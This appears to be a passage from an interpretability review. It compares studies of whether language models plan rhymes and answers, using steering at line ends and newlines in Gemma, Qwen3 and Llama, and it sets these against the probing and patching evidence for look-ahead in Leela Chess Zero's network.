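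A change in grammar is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B questions such as how many keys are left after 4 of 7 are lost, and steered the model between the answers 1 and 3.

| Correct answer | Verb changed by steering | Number changed by steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

When the answer was 1, steering often changed "is" to "are" but never changed the number to 3, so it may have acted on the verb alone. The question about the keys is better evidence of a plan. Steering produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%, while adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1". But there were only ten test questions for each answer, so one question with a 93% effect could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

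### The conflict over couplets in Qwen3

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in couplets in every model they tested, including Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found forward planning but no strong evidence of backward planning. Both groups steered the model at the end of the first line and examined the line it wrote next.

Maar and colleagues used ten groups of rhymes. Each group had 85 first lines for calculating the steering directions and 20 for testing, and they sampled 50 couplets per test line. To test for backward planning, they removed each couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the model complete the remaining text. For example, the prompt might be "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model wrote "trick" more often than chance, the words before it must have favoured that rhyme, because "brick",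 the last word of the first line, was no longer in the prompt.

All the models produced the original rhyme again more often than chance. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the model produced rhymes from the other groups. After steering, the models produced the new rhyme again about as often as they had the original without steering.

Hanna and Ameisen started with 985 first lines. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme by multiplying their values by −3, and added those for a new rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the line the model had written with steering and from the one it had written without. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards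 the new rhyme again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words of the steered line had not made that rhyme any more likely.

If s is the line written with steering and u the line written without, both missing their last word, the comparisons are roughly

Maar and colleagues: P(new rhyme | s) against P(new rhyme | u),

Hanna and Ameisen: P(new rhyme | first line, s, steering) against P(new rhyme | first line, u, steering).

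The main difference is that Hanna and Ameisen leave the steering on while the model chooses the last word. Strong steering could hide a real difference between the lines. Suppose the new rhyme has a probability of 5% after u and 12.5% after s. If steering adds 6 to the log-odds in both cases, the probabilities become nearly equal, at about 95% and 98%.

Steering succeeded only about 40% of the time, so it didn't overwhelm the context in every couplet. But it may have overwhelmed the context in some couplets and failed in the rest, for example where the rule for finding rhyme features had missed some of them. Preparation in the line would make little difference in either kind of couplet. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the steered lines with steering turned off, but they kept the first line in place and measured only how often the original rhyme returned.

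Maar and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness, because it can give a positive result when the model has no plan. First lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to be about certain subjects, and a second line on the same subject will often suit one of those words. Their steering experiment partly controls for this by changing the target rhyme while keeping the first line the same. But they calculated the steering direction from lines with different endings, so steering may also change the subject.

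Their test also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans. If the rhyme first affects the model's output when it writes "in the", the line still leads naturally to "night", and the test counts this as backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3 that seem to work this way, promoting a specific word such as "night" shortly before the model writes it. When they used these features to steer ordinary stories, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes adapted its wording to the target word, as in "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of its outputs contained the target word, led up to it and made sense.

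The two studies are therefore compatible if Qwen3 adjusts a few words before the rhyme but rarely builds the whole line around it. Removing the last two, three or four words instead of one would test this. If the rhyme returned less often as more words were removed, the words that prepare for it would have to be among the last few.

### Steering at the newline in Gemma-2-9B

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This largely agrees with Ma and Rui, who found a strong newline effect only in Gemma-3-27B but did not test Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-2-9B result suggests that a newline effect doesn't require a very large network.

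The studies seem to disagree more than they do because they draw different conclusions from similar results. When a model gets the rhyme from "fright" and not from the newline, Ma and Rui conclude that it has no causally active planning site at the newline. Maar and colleagues still call this planning if the rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

The steering results fit the behavior of a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after a first line ending in such a word. The feature doesn't respond to the newline after the second line, when the couplet is complete. Steering toward this feature at the first newline, and away from one for words that rhyme with "deep", produced a rhyme with "night" in 832 of 1,000 samples. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the newline in this way, and steering at the newline has little effect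 in that model.

Steering at the newline was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that this is because some information about the original rhyme still reaches later positions directly from the last word. Two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B attend to both positions while the model generates the second line.

To test these heads, Maar and colleagues found points where steering changed the next words before the rhyme itself. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the model preferred "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. They measured the logit difference between the opening tokens of the two continuations. Without steering it was −2.6, and with steering it was 5.48. Inserting only the two heads' steered outputs gave 4.61, so they recovered

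(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 7.21 / 8.08 ≈ 89%

of the effect. In three other couplets they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. Four couplets are too few for a reliable average, but the result shows the rhyme affecting a word that doesn't rhyme. The heads made a large difference only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line, which again suggests planning over a short distance.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the newline activations represent a particular word. They collected first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the ending of the next line, calculated a steering direction from those lines' newline activations, and applied it after a line ending in "tight". The two words rhyme, so a representation of the sound alone could not favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and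 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

The activations at the newline in Gemma-3-27B therefore seem to encode more than a rhyme sound. They may not encode a chosen word, because lines that suggest "night" also tend to describe darkness, and steering towards that subject would also favour "night". The steering direction came from only a handful of lines, which makes it more likely that it reflects their subject.

### Chess, where probing and patching agree

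In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether a network considers future moves before choosing its next one. They used only the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines it with a search through possible moves. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They looked at the player's next move, the opponent's reply and the player's move after that, which they call the third move.

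They patched activations from a slightly altered board into the original one, one square and layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct next move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered one and the one where the next move would land, the largest effect on each board averaged 0.55.

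One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the next move's square. Blocking this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.

A probe then identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. The probe calculated a probability for each square y,

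P(y) = softmax(hᵧᵀUᵀVh₁ + c),

where hᵧ is the activation at square y, h₁ is the activation at the next move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. An attention head compares two positions in the same way when it decides where to attend. Jenner and colleagues chose this form because of the head they had found, so the probe looked for the information in a form that the network was already known to use. The agreement between probing and patching is therefore less independent than it would be if they had designed the probe first.

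The choice of puzzles also made agreement more likely. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. A simple rule based on the current position would probably fail on many of these, so a probe could not easily predict the third move without using something Leela had computed. Each puzzle also had a known best sequence of moves, so the researchers knew in advance which squares to test.

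They also used the weaker network to choose the altered boards. They made many small random changes to each position and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. This made the patches more likely to change information about future moves than simple features of the board.

They measured whether information about a later move affected an earlier one, which is the equivalent of backward planning. This measure also suits the question better than the one used in most couplet experiments, which test only whether information about the rhyme affects the rhyme itself.

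Jenner and colleagues say they selected positions where look-ahead was especially likely, which limits what their result shows about Leela's play in general. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's next move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Studying chess doesn't guarantee such clear results either, since in the study of pins a control direction had a larger effect than the pin direction.

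Later work found that Leela's look-ahead varies with the position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so the network may compute a good continuation and still output a different move. A language model could similarly represent a planned rhyme but write a different word, and a test that checks only the final word would miss the plan.
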